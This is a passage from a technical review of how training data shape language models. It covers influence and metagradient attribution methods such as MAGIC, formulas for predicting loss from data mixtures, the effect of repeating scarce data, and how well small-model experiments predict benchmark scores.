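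Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes influence without the inverse Hessian. Training is a sequence of updates, each of which uses a batch of examples to change the model's state. MAGIC starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backward through the updates. At each update, it uses the chain rule to compute how much the output depends on the importance of each example in the batch and on the state before the update. It adds the first result to a running total for each example and uses the second to process the previous update. When MAGIC reaches the start of training, each example's total is its exact influence on that model's output. Researchers use the term "metagradient" for a derivative like this, taken through training with respect to a choice made before training.

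The difference shows up if training on the ten numbers starts at $\theta=0$ and stops after one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The average pull at 0 is 5, so the model ends at 2.5. The number 14 contributed $0.5\times14/10=0.7$ of that, and without it the same step would have ended at 1.8. The derivative through the step is exactly 0.7. The classical formula, applied at 2.5, gives a shift of $(2.5-14)/10=-1.15$ for removing 14, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum.

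Working backward requires every intermediate state of the model, and storing them all would take far too much memory. MAGIC instead saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the training between them to recover the other states as needed, according to *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to estimate how individual robot demonstrations affect a trained robot's performance.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from scratch, fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B on roughly 270,000 instruction-following examples. When they dropped 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma, and the size of its predicted changes was nearly right too. EK-FAC and TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored below 0.4, and on Gemma they were no better than guessing. MAGIC's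 scores fell when they dropped more of the data, up to 20%.

These results are for a fixed seed, so the same 0.97 accuracy should not be expected for a new model trained with a new seed. The fixed seed probably also explains part of the gap between the methods, because EK-FAC uses only the finished model and cannot account for the course of a particular training run. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would estimate the average effect, but it would take many times more compute.

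MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this takes only 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less than EK-FAC or TRAK would need. For 1,000 test questions, it takes as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while EK-FAC and TRAK need about the same amount as for one. MAGIC also works only if slightly changing an example's importance changes the derivative only slightly, which is not true of many standard training routines. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust the optimizer for their language models. Another fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the rest of the run, but this leaves out the earliest data.

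In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of backward passes. Because differentiation is linear, a single pass can start from a weighted mix of many test examples' gradients and return the same mix of their influences. With well-chosen mixes, they estimated the influences for 500 test examples from 50 or 100 backward passes, plus one forward pass per mix, which takes less compute than a backward pass. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on simple children's stories. The table compares the LDS of their best method with that of exact MAGIC.

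| Training run | Share of data dropped | 500 passes (exact) | 100 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Stories, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Stories, fine-tuning | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Using a tenth of the passes therefore lowers the score by about 60%. That is still better than spending the 50 passes on 50 individual test examples, which scored 0.22 on CIFAR-10 with 1% dropped. A second method from the same paper recovered the influence scores much more accurately but had a lower LDS, because a few test examples with very large influences dominate the total error, while the LDS counts all test examples equally.

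When 5% of the data was dropped, MAGIC's scores fell noticeably for models trained from scratch but not for fine-tuned ones. The effect of training data seems to be much closer to linear in a short fine-tuning run from a fixed checkpoint than in a full training run. This is encouraging for predicting the effects of fine-tuning data, but near-perfect fine-tuning results are weak evidence about pretraining, where nobody has run this test on a large language model.

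### Small removals and large changes of composition

An influence function is a slope measured at the current training set, so it gives a linear approximation of the effect of changing that set. The approximation is accurate for small enough changes, but the part it leaves out grows with the square of the change. If the change is ten times as large, the predicted effect is ten times as large and the part left out is a hundred times as large. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed larger shares of a training set.

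Adding up individual effects also misses interactions between examples, as it does in datamodels. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the approximation makes group effects additive, while the true effect of removing a group and retraining may not be additive.

Dropping a random 1% of the data also changes its overall makeup even less than dropping a random half, as is done to fit datamodels. We therefore can't tell from an LDS of 0.97 on such removals how well the method would predict the effect of doubling the share of code.

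Unlike datamodels, influence functions can score text that was never in the training set, because the formula needs only an example's gradient. But the score is again a slope, the effect of adding a very small amount of the new text to the training data.

### Do influential examples contain what the model learned?

In most studies of influence in pretraining, researchers cannot check their results because nobody knows which documents a large model's abilities came from. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) created cases where the source was known. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and found all the training sentences that had it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it must have learned to do so from the removed sentences,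 and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical phenomena included reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. Each test compared a correct sentence with a minimally different wrong one, and the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version. To limit the computation, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences. The facts were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and the goal was to find the training sentences that mention both.

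Removing the sentences mostly worked for grammar. With the largest corpus, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removal worked less well for facts. The model trained on Wikipedia recalled roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still recalled all but 261 of them, probably because the models can often guess an answer from related text.

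For the test cases that did depend on the removed sentences, the best methods found those sentences much more reliably for some properties than for others. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the target property for constructions like "there are few cars", compared with up to 51% for question structure and for words like "anymore", and only 30% for reflexives. For facts, the figure was at most 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. A version of EK-FAC without the final correction did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. The worst results consistently came from ignoring curvature entirely. These results come from small models with one seed for each corpus size, so the exact percentages could easily change.

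Many of the other highly ranked sentences were less directly relevant. For reflexives, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help because it also links a pronoun to the right noun. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some look more like artifacts, such as the roughly one fifth that were fragments without a verb ("Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

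Keyword search is a useful baseline because it needs no model. The standard version, BM25, ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one extra step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's raised it by 0.83.

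In a separate test using sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by less than TrackStar's choices did (0.52 points compared with 0.90). For a question about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. The probability comparison favors TrackStar because one extra step at the end of training is very close to what a gradient score approximates. It also does not show what the model would have been like without those passages. Chang and colleagues also found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

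BM25 did worse on facts in the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, mainly because of how they ranked sentences. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ by one word, so a keyword comparison of the two gives a high score to any sentence that mentions France. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct sentence alone. For reflexives, where the one differing word is the right one to search for, it found the target sentences every time. Keyword search is probably the right first step for finding where a fact appears in the training data.

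Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the indirectly relevant sentences, so their results don't show whether those sentences mattered. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this for 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order.

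Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five starting points. The median extra drop was about 12 points. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest, or, in the five cases where there were enough of them, 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had never learned well, so the maximum of 44 points is not typical.

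Because these removals were targeted and had large effects, they are better evidence that influence scores can find text that matters than a high LDS on random subsets is. They don't show that the scores can predict how much the text matters, because Dai and colleagues used the scores only to choose sentences. The result also makes it harder to forecast behavior from properties of the content. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon, so counting the sentences that contain it would miss most of the text the models learned it from.

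## How well do mixture proportions predict loss and benchmark scores?

Developers planning a pretraining run often have to decide how much of the text should come from each source, such as whether code should be 10% or 30%. This is a coarser choice than which documents to keep. Researchers can vary a source's share from 0% to 100%, which is much more than they vary individual examples, and a few dozen small training runs cover much of that range.

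### Fitting a formula to a few mixtures

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained small language models on different mixtures of the same sources and looked for a formula that links the mixture to the loss. They began with two sources, code from GitHub and web pages. Above a constant, the loss on each source fell exponentially as that source's share rose. For several sources, their formula is

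$$L_i=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}r_j\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on new text from source $i$ and $r_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the training data. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the size of the rest. Each $t_{ij}$ measures how training on source $j$ affects the loss on source $i$, with negative values meaning that it helps.

For example, suppose the loss on code is $1.0+1.5e^{-2r}$ when code makes up a share $r$ of the training data. The loss is then 2.23 at 10% code, 1.82 at 30% and 1.55 at 50%. Someone who had trained models on only these three mixtures could work out the rest of the curve. The first 20 percentage points of added code lower the loss by 0.41, and the next 20 lower it by 0.27, about two-thirds as much. Another 20 should lower it by about 0.18, to 1.37 at 70%.

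Raising the share of code lowers the share of everything else. If the loss on web text is $3.0+0.5e^{-3(1-r)}$, the average of the two losses is 2.63 with 10% code, 2.29 with 74% code and 2.35 with 100% code. The two fitted curves therefore predict that the best mixture is 74% code if both losses matter equally.

Ye and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it on 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and predicting the losses for 8 others. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. These errors were 92% to 96% smaller than those from always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses in the fitting data, which would have been 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. If the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.008 here, as in the 300-million-parameter models mentioned earlier, even perfect forecasts would be off by about 0.006 on average. The predictions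 for books and web pages are therefore probably close to the noise ceiling.

However, this was a fairly easy test. The mixtures differed widely, with shares rising from zero in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and the new mixtures lay among the ones used for fitting. Ye and colleagues note that many formulas predict well under these conditions, and a formula with more constants did about as well in their comparison. The good fit shows that loss changes smoothly with the mixture but is only weak evidence for this formula.

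Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason why the loss on one source depends on the shares of the others. They assume that sources share their most common skills, such as basic grammar, but not their rare ones, and that a model has room for a limited number of skills. Adding code then makes more of the rare code skills worth learning, and these take up room that rare skills from other sources would have used. The amount of data matters too, because a model learns a skill less accurately if it has seen few examples of it. A formula built on these assumptions matched measured losses better than earlier formulas did, with fewer constants to fit.

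### Ranking mixtures with tiny models

Loss can be predicted without choosing a formula in advance. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 proxy models of 1 million parameters, each on a different mixture of 17 sources. They used standard regression methods to predict the loss on web text from the 17 shares. To test the predictions, they trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on new mixtures, using 25 times as many tokens per model as for the proxies.

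A method based on decision trees predicted the order of these 64 mixtures with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for linear regression. Decision trees can represent interactions between sources, so the gap suggests that the effects of the shares do not simply add up. All 512 small runs together took about 2% of the computation of one large run. Training many proxies briefly also worked better than training a few for longer, as 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens each gave better rankings than 128 runs of 0.8 billion.

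Liu and colleagues are skeptical of simple mixing laws. When they plotted the loss on each source against that source's own share, most sources, including web text, did not follow a simple curve. This is a good objection to any law that uses only one source's share, but a weaker one to the formula from Ye and colleagues, which uses the shares of all sources.

The two teams also disagree about whether the best mixture for a small model is the best for a large one. RegMix assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every scale. Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures using models of several sizes, and the largest group that kept the same order across sizes contained only 10.

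These results are more compatible than they look. Suppose a small model and a larger model give the same ranking of 20 mixtures, except that the first and second are swapped, the third and fourth are swapped, and so on. The largest set of mixtures that both models rank in the same order has only 10 members, but the rank correlation is still 0.985. Small models can therefore be very good at separating strong mixtures from weak ones and still be unreliable at choosing among the best few. A developer who has already ruled out the clearly bad mixtures needs to choose among the best few, and a high correlation over very different mixtures is little evidence that a small model can do that.

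*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several methods that tune the mixture during training also rely on implicit mixing laws. It attributes their inconsistent performance to inaccurate values for the constants in those laws. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, lists limited transfer across models, data sources and validation sets among the field's main unsolved problems.

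### Extrapolating to larger models

Ye and colleagues do not assume that the order stays fixed. They train models of 70 to 410 million parameters on each of 20 mixtures, extrapolate the loss first to a longer training run and then to a larger model, and fit the mixing law to the results. They used this procedure to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The model matched the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the training steps, and its final loss was about what the default mixture would have reached with 48% more steps.

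The predicted losses were lower than the real ones, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the two extrapolation steps. They still found a better mixture, because an error that affects all mixtures about equally doesn't change their ranking.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, with source shares $h_i$, the simpler of their two laws is

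$$L=E+\frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}}+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The mixture appears only in the second term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the other law, $A$ and $B$ also depend on the mixture, and the best mixture can change as models grow. About 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit the laws, depending on the number of sources.

The team fitted both laws on language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict losses for four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. With the simpler law, the average error ranged from 0.3% of the loss on one collection of web text to 4.5% on Wikipedia. With the other law, the error was lower on Wikipedia, at 2.1%, but rose from 1.2% to 2.5% on code.

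These percentages are relative to the loss itself, so they overstate how useful the law is for choosing a mixture. If every candidate mixture gave a loss between 2.46 and 2.54, always predicting 2.50 would be off by less than 2%. It would be more useful to know how much of the difference in loss between mixtures the law explains, but that can't be calculated from a single mixture at 7 billion parameters.

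Shukor and colleagues also trained four 7-billion-parameter models to compare mixtures directly. The mixture they chose with their law for low average loss on the seven training sources had the lowest average. A different mixture, chosen for low loss on a set of high-quality assistant conversations, did best on those conversations. Both beat equal shares and the data set's default proportions.

### When the good data run out

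The mixing laws above assume an unlimited supply of new text from every source. Developers often have only a little of the text they value most, so they repeat it during training. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed that this repetition can ruin predictions from small experiments. They mixed web text with WikiText, about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on new Wikipedia text.

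For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full budget of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% web text. With one-sixteenth as many tokens, the best mixture for the same model contained no web text, so the small experiment missed the right share by 85 percentage points.

The problem is that the short run had only about 232 million tokens. If trained on WikiText alone, the short run would use each article just twice, while the full run would use each one 32 times. The best mixture for the full run is 15% WikiText, which uses each article about five times.

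The fix is to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the token budget. A run of $T$ tokens that draws a share $h$ from a source with $n$ tokens repeats that source $Th/n$ times, so dividing both $T$ and $n$ by 16 leaves the number of repetitions unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues used one-sixteenth of WikiText in the short run, the error in the web share fell from 0.85 to 0.10. With biomedical abstracts in place of WikiText, it fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

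An error of 0.10 may make very little difference. For Wikipedia, the team could not statistically distinguish the loss with 80% web text from the loss with 85%. They trained most configurations only once, but repeating some with other seeds changed the loss by at most 0.0085.

Matching the repetition rate didn't always help. For a model with 30 million parameters, it raised the single-run error from 0.25 to 0.55. Small models do best with many more repetitions (about 24 in the full run), so the shrunken source had too little distinct text for them to learn from.

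The researchers also predicted the best mixture without matching repetition, by finding the best share at several smaller token budgets and extending the trend to the full budget. For the largest model, the errors were 0.05 with three budgets and 0.01 with four, compared with 0.22 and 0.11 when they matched repetition. However, a single run at each budget would take a total of 44% of the full run's tokens with three budgets and 94% with four, and finding the best share at each budget takes several runs.

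### Why repetition changes the best mixture

A second reading of a document usually teaches a model less than the first. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, describe this with an effective amount of data. If a source has $D$ distinct tokens and the model reads them $r$ times, they count as

$$D\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

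tokens of new text, where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the training runs. If $r_1$ were 5, five readings would be worth about 3.8 readings of new text and twenty would be worth about 5.9. No number of readings would be worth more than 6.

With a small training budget, the model can draw a large share of its data from the scarce source in only a few passes, and nearly every pass is worth as much as new text. With a larger budget, the same share takes more passes, each worth less than the one before, while the web text is still new. At some point, another token of web text helps more than another repeated token. Heavy repetition can also raise the model's loss on new text, because the model begins to memorize the repeated text.

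Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters to measure these effects. The best number of repetitions for the scarce source reached 15 to 20, well above the usual rule of thumb of about four for training on a single repeated source. They attribute the difference to the steady supply of new text from the other source. The best share of scarce data in the mixture depends on the training budget. With 50 million tokens of German and unlimited English, it was 9.5% German for the smallest model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model trained on about five times as many tokens, which is roughly 20 repetitions in both cases.

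They report how much of the variance in loss their formula explains, which few papers on mixtures do. The table compares their formula with a similar one that treats repeated text as new. For the first four rows, they fitted each formula on the first half of training and tested it on the second half. For the last two, they fitted each formula on smaller models and tested it on the largest.

| Scarce data and test | Counts repetition | Ignores repetition |
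|---|---|---|
| German, later in training | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Math, later in training | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Top-quality web text, later in training | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers, later in training | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| German, larger model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Math, larger model | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Counting repetition clearly helps, but much less for a larger model, where both formulas leave at least a quarter of the variance unexplained. The figures also give more weight to runs with heavy repetition and include variation due to training length and the amount of scarce data, so they do not measure how much variance the mixture alone explains.

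### Picking the better corpus for a benchmark

A mixture that lowers the loss should also improve benchmark scores, but the link varies by task. Across the 64 large models in RegMix, average accuracy on 13 benchmarks ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%. On Lambada, where models predict the last word of a passage, scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. On Social IQA, where they answer questions about everyday social situations, all 64 scored between 32.4% and 33.9%, so there was almost no variation to predict.

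Loss on web text predicted some benchmark scores very well. Its correlation with scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, was close to 1. Yet the mixture that RegMix picked for its low web loss averaged 47.3% over 14 benchmarks, only slightly more than the 46.8% from training on web text alone. On one reading comprehension test, the RegMix mixture scored 51.7%, compared with 54.3% for a hand-designed mixture.

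In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of whether small models can be used to pick the better training data. They prepared 25 corpora, some from different sources and others made by filtering or mixing the same sources differently. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus with three seeds, for 1,050 models in total. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that led to higher scores in a small model also led to higher scores at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds.

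Models with 150 million parameters picked the right corpus in about 80% of pairs. Since guessing would get 50%, this is well short of perfect, and roughly equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.6 on the scale known as Kendall's tau, which counts correctly ordered pairs minus wrongly ordered ones. (RegMix used a different kind of rank correlation, which usually gives higher values.)

Seed noise accounts for some of the mistakes. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points of accuracy for some corpora on most tasks. Suppose two corpora truly differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is also 1 point. Averages over three seeds would then put them in the wrong order about 11% of the time, and even a forecaster who knew the true difference would be marked wrong on those pairs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the error rate rises to about 27%.

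Tasks varied greatly in how easy they were to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could identify the better corpus with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the large runs. Predicting MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, also took fairly little computation, while HellaSwag took much more. Predictions for Social IQA were unreliable at every size. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than guessing came from unfinished runs of the largest models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues found that a task is easier to predict if its scores vary little between seeds or differ widely between corpora.

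Measuring the probability a small model gives the right answer, instead of its accuracy, can also improve predictions. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer has the highest probability, so a model that always ranks it second scores the same as one that gives it no probability. The probability of the right answer shows differences between corpora even in very small models. With this measure, predictions for two code-writing benchmarks went from close to guessing to about 80% correct, but predictions for two math benchmarks stayed close to guessing.

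### Do benchmark scores follow scaling laws?

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate benchmark scores from small models. The usual method is to predict the loss from the amount of computation, then convert the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat near the accuracy of random guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the best possible score.

The shape of the curve explains much of the difficulty. Suppose accuracy on a test with four options is

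$$0.25+\frac{0.70}{1+e^{10(L-1)}}.$$

Lowering the loss from 1.5 to 1.4 raises accuracy only from 25.5% to 26.3%, while lowering it from 1.05 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 51% to 69%. Small models on the flat part of the curve are therefore almost no help in predicting where accuracy will start to rise quickly. On the steep part, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 3.5 points in accuracy. By comparison, average accuracy differed by only 4.2 points across all 64 RegMix mixtures.

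Several studies report successful extrapolation. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier papers that predicted benchmark scores in two steps. Shukor and colleagues found that the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on assistant conversations also produced the best overall benchmark results at 7 billion parameters. The model trained on it scored 37% on MMLU, while the one trained on the default mixture scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that mixtures from its law gave higher benchmark accuracy than other methods with less computation. Its largest test model had 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion were active at a time.

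DataDecide provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It tested eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none picked the better corpus more reliably than ranking the corpora at one small size with the same amount of computation. Extrapolation should in principle do better, because it can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. The trend lines often crossed, but the team could rarely tell a real crossing from noise. Errors in the fitted curves seem to have cancelled any benefit from predicting crossings.

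Some of the successes are only partial. In the experiment by Shukor and colleagues, the default mixture scored best of the four on the harder ARC science questions, at 43% compared with 40% for the others. A 3-point gap between single runs could be noise. Zhou and colleagues measured only loss, so they leave open whether their best mixtures would also score best on benchmarks.

These two sets of results partly measure different things. The successes with mixtures mostly show that a mixture with a low predicted loss tends to give good benchmark results overall, and a forecast can be far off and still identify such a mixture. DataDecide tests predictions of the order of every pair of corpora, including pairs that differ by less than the noise. Small experiments are already useful for choosing a decent mixture, but the evidence that they can predict a particular mixture's score on a particular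 task is good for a few benchmarks and poor for many others.

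## How much depends on data rather than architecture, scale or chance?

Mixture experiments usually keep the architecture and training recipe fixed, so they can show that data matter but not how much compared with a developer's other choices. To make that comparison, researchers either vary several factors in turn or study public models that already differ in all of them.

### Data and the loss-to-loss curve

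Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines a model's test results once it has reached a given loss on ordinary text. They plotted two losses of the same model against each other. The horizontal axis shows the loss on new web text, and the vertical axis shows the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. Both losses fall during training, so a model's checkpoints trace a curve toward the bottom left. The curve follows

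$$L_{\text{test}}=K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}},$$

where the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data set could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

The team used more than 6,000 checkpoints from public models and models they trained themselves. Their own models used either the Llama or the Mamba architecture. Llama is a transformer, the standard design, which gives each new token direct access to all the earlier ones. Mamba compresses the earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size. The team did not have every combination of data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so they compared models that matched on two of these and differed in the third. If both sets of checkpoints fall on one curve, the third factor does not affect how loss on text translates into loss on tests.

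Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. The tokenizer had a minor effect, the architecture had very little, and model size and optimizer settings had almost none. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after some 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tests |
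|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web text) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (many sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict ordinary text equally well, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Across the six models, data accounts for about 98% of the variance in test loss and architecture for less than 1%. These shares depend on which models are compared, and FineWeb-Edu is unusually well suited to exam-style questions.

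Architecture can matter more on individual tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the loss was 5.27 for Mamba and 5.73 for Llama when both had trained on FineWeb-Edu, although their losses on new FineWeb-Edu text were identical. A pair of slightly smaller models showed a similar gap. Training Llama on C4 instead raised its ARC Easy loss by 0.52, so the architecture mattered nearly as much as the data on this test.

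The result also covers only conventional designs. Some public models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they use the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and test accuracy.

### What the curve leaves out

Data largely determine which loss-to-loss curve a model follows, but architecture, size and length of training have a large effect on how far along the curve it gets. The curve doesn't show how much computation a model needed to reach a given point. Suppose one architecture reaches a text loss of 3.6 after 8 billion tokens and another needs 16 billion. If both are then at the same point on the same curve, the plot shows no difference between them, but a developer who can train on only 8 billion tokens would get a clearly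 worse model from the second architecture.

Loss on the correct answer also differs from accuracy. Mamba's loss on the harder ARC questions followed the curve well, even though its accuracy never rose above guessing. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how benchmark performance changes with pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely.

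*Physics of Language Models* shows that architecture can substantially affect what a model learns. It compared transformers with three "linear" models, including a newer version of Mamba, all trained on the same artificial data. In one task, the model sees a shuffled list of links between items, such as A to B and B to C, and must name the item several links after a given one without writing out the steps. Transformers managed 8 links in one version of the task and 16 in another, while the linear models managed about 4 in both. The summaries into which the linear models compress the list had ample room for all of it, but small errors in compressing and retrieving it built up with every link. The linear models did store roughly 40% more facts than the transformers.

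Both findings can be true because the tests behind the loss-to-loss curves are mostly short questions that require little information from earlier in the text, and linear models are weak at using such information. In training runs on real web text, linear models did worse at retrieving information from a document. According to the paper, Mamba-like models often reach a lower loss early in training by memorizing quickly, then do poorly on complex reasoning. Two models with the same data and the same loss can therefore behave differently on tasks that one architecture handles poorly.

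### Predicting the scores of public models

Public models cover a far wider range of sizes and designs than any one laboratory could train for an experiment. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gathered 92 public models without post-training, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, architectural details and number of training tokens, along with the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in its training data.

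Many developers do not publish how much of each type of text they trained on, so the team also sampled thousands of texts from each model, starting from an empty prompt, and used a classifier to sort them by type. Where the true shares were known, the estimated and true shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92.

They then used decision trees to predict benchmark scores and tested the predictions on models left out of the fitting. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The first column of errors comes from always guessing the median score.

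| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and token count | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday descriptions) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples given) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Adding features beyond model size and token count reduced prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The added features describe both architecture and data, so the gain can't be attributed to data alone. But apart from features related to scale, the most influential ones were mostly about data. Among the architectural features, the type of normalization and the method of encoding word positions mattered in a few cases.

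Predicting HellaSwag scores from model size and token count removes 68% of the error from guessing the median, and adding all the other features raises this only to 74%. Scale explains this much partly because the largest of the 92 models has 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. If all the models had been the same size and had trained on the same number of tokens, scale would have explained none of the differences in their scores. A developer with a fixed budget chooses among models of nearly equal scale, so data composition may matter more in that choice than it does across these 92 models.

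TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, comes closest to measuring a disposition. Its scores differ little between models, and even predictions based on the full set of features have only 38% less error than guessing the median. Models whose sampled texts looked more like web pages tended to score lower.

That last result could easily mislead, because design choices in public models vary together. If developers who use less web text also filter it more carefully, a regression may attribute an improvement from the filtering to the smaller web share. Adding more models of the same kind would not help, since the two choices would still vary together. Liu and colleagues note that design trends change and that developers choose which models to release, so their associations are not evidence of cause.

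The researchers tested two of the associations by training models of 460 million parameters. The regressions had suggested that 15% to 25% code is a good compromise between coding and language tasks, and that more web text lowers TruthfulQA scores. The new results mostly matched, except that models did slightly better on a loss-based version of TruthfulQA with 50% web text than with 30%, although accuracy moved in the expected direction. The training runs were stopped after a tenth of their planned length.

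A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers many more models but has no direct measure of their data. It analyzes the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Which developer made the model explained 14% to 34%, depending on the models included, and 32% to 47% was specific to individual models. Progress shared across the field explained the rest.

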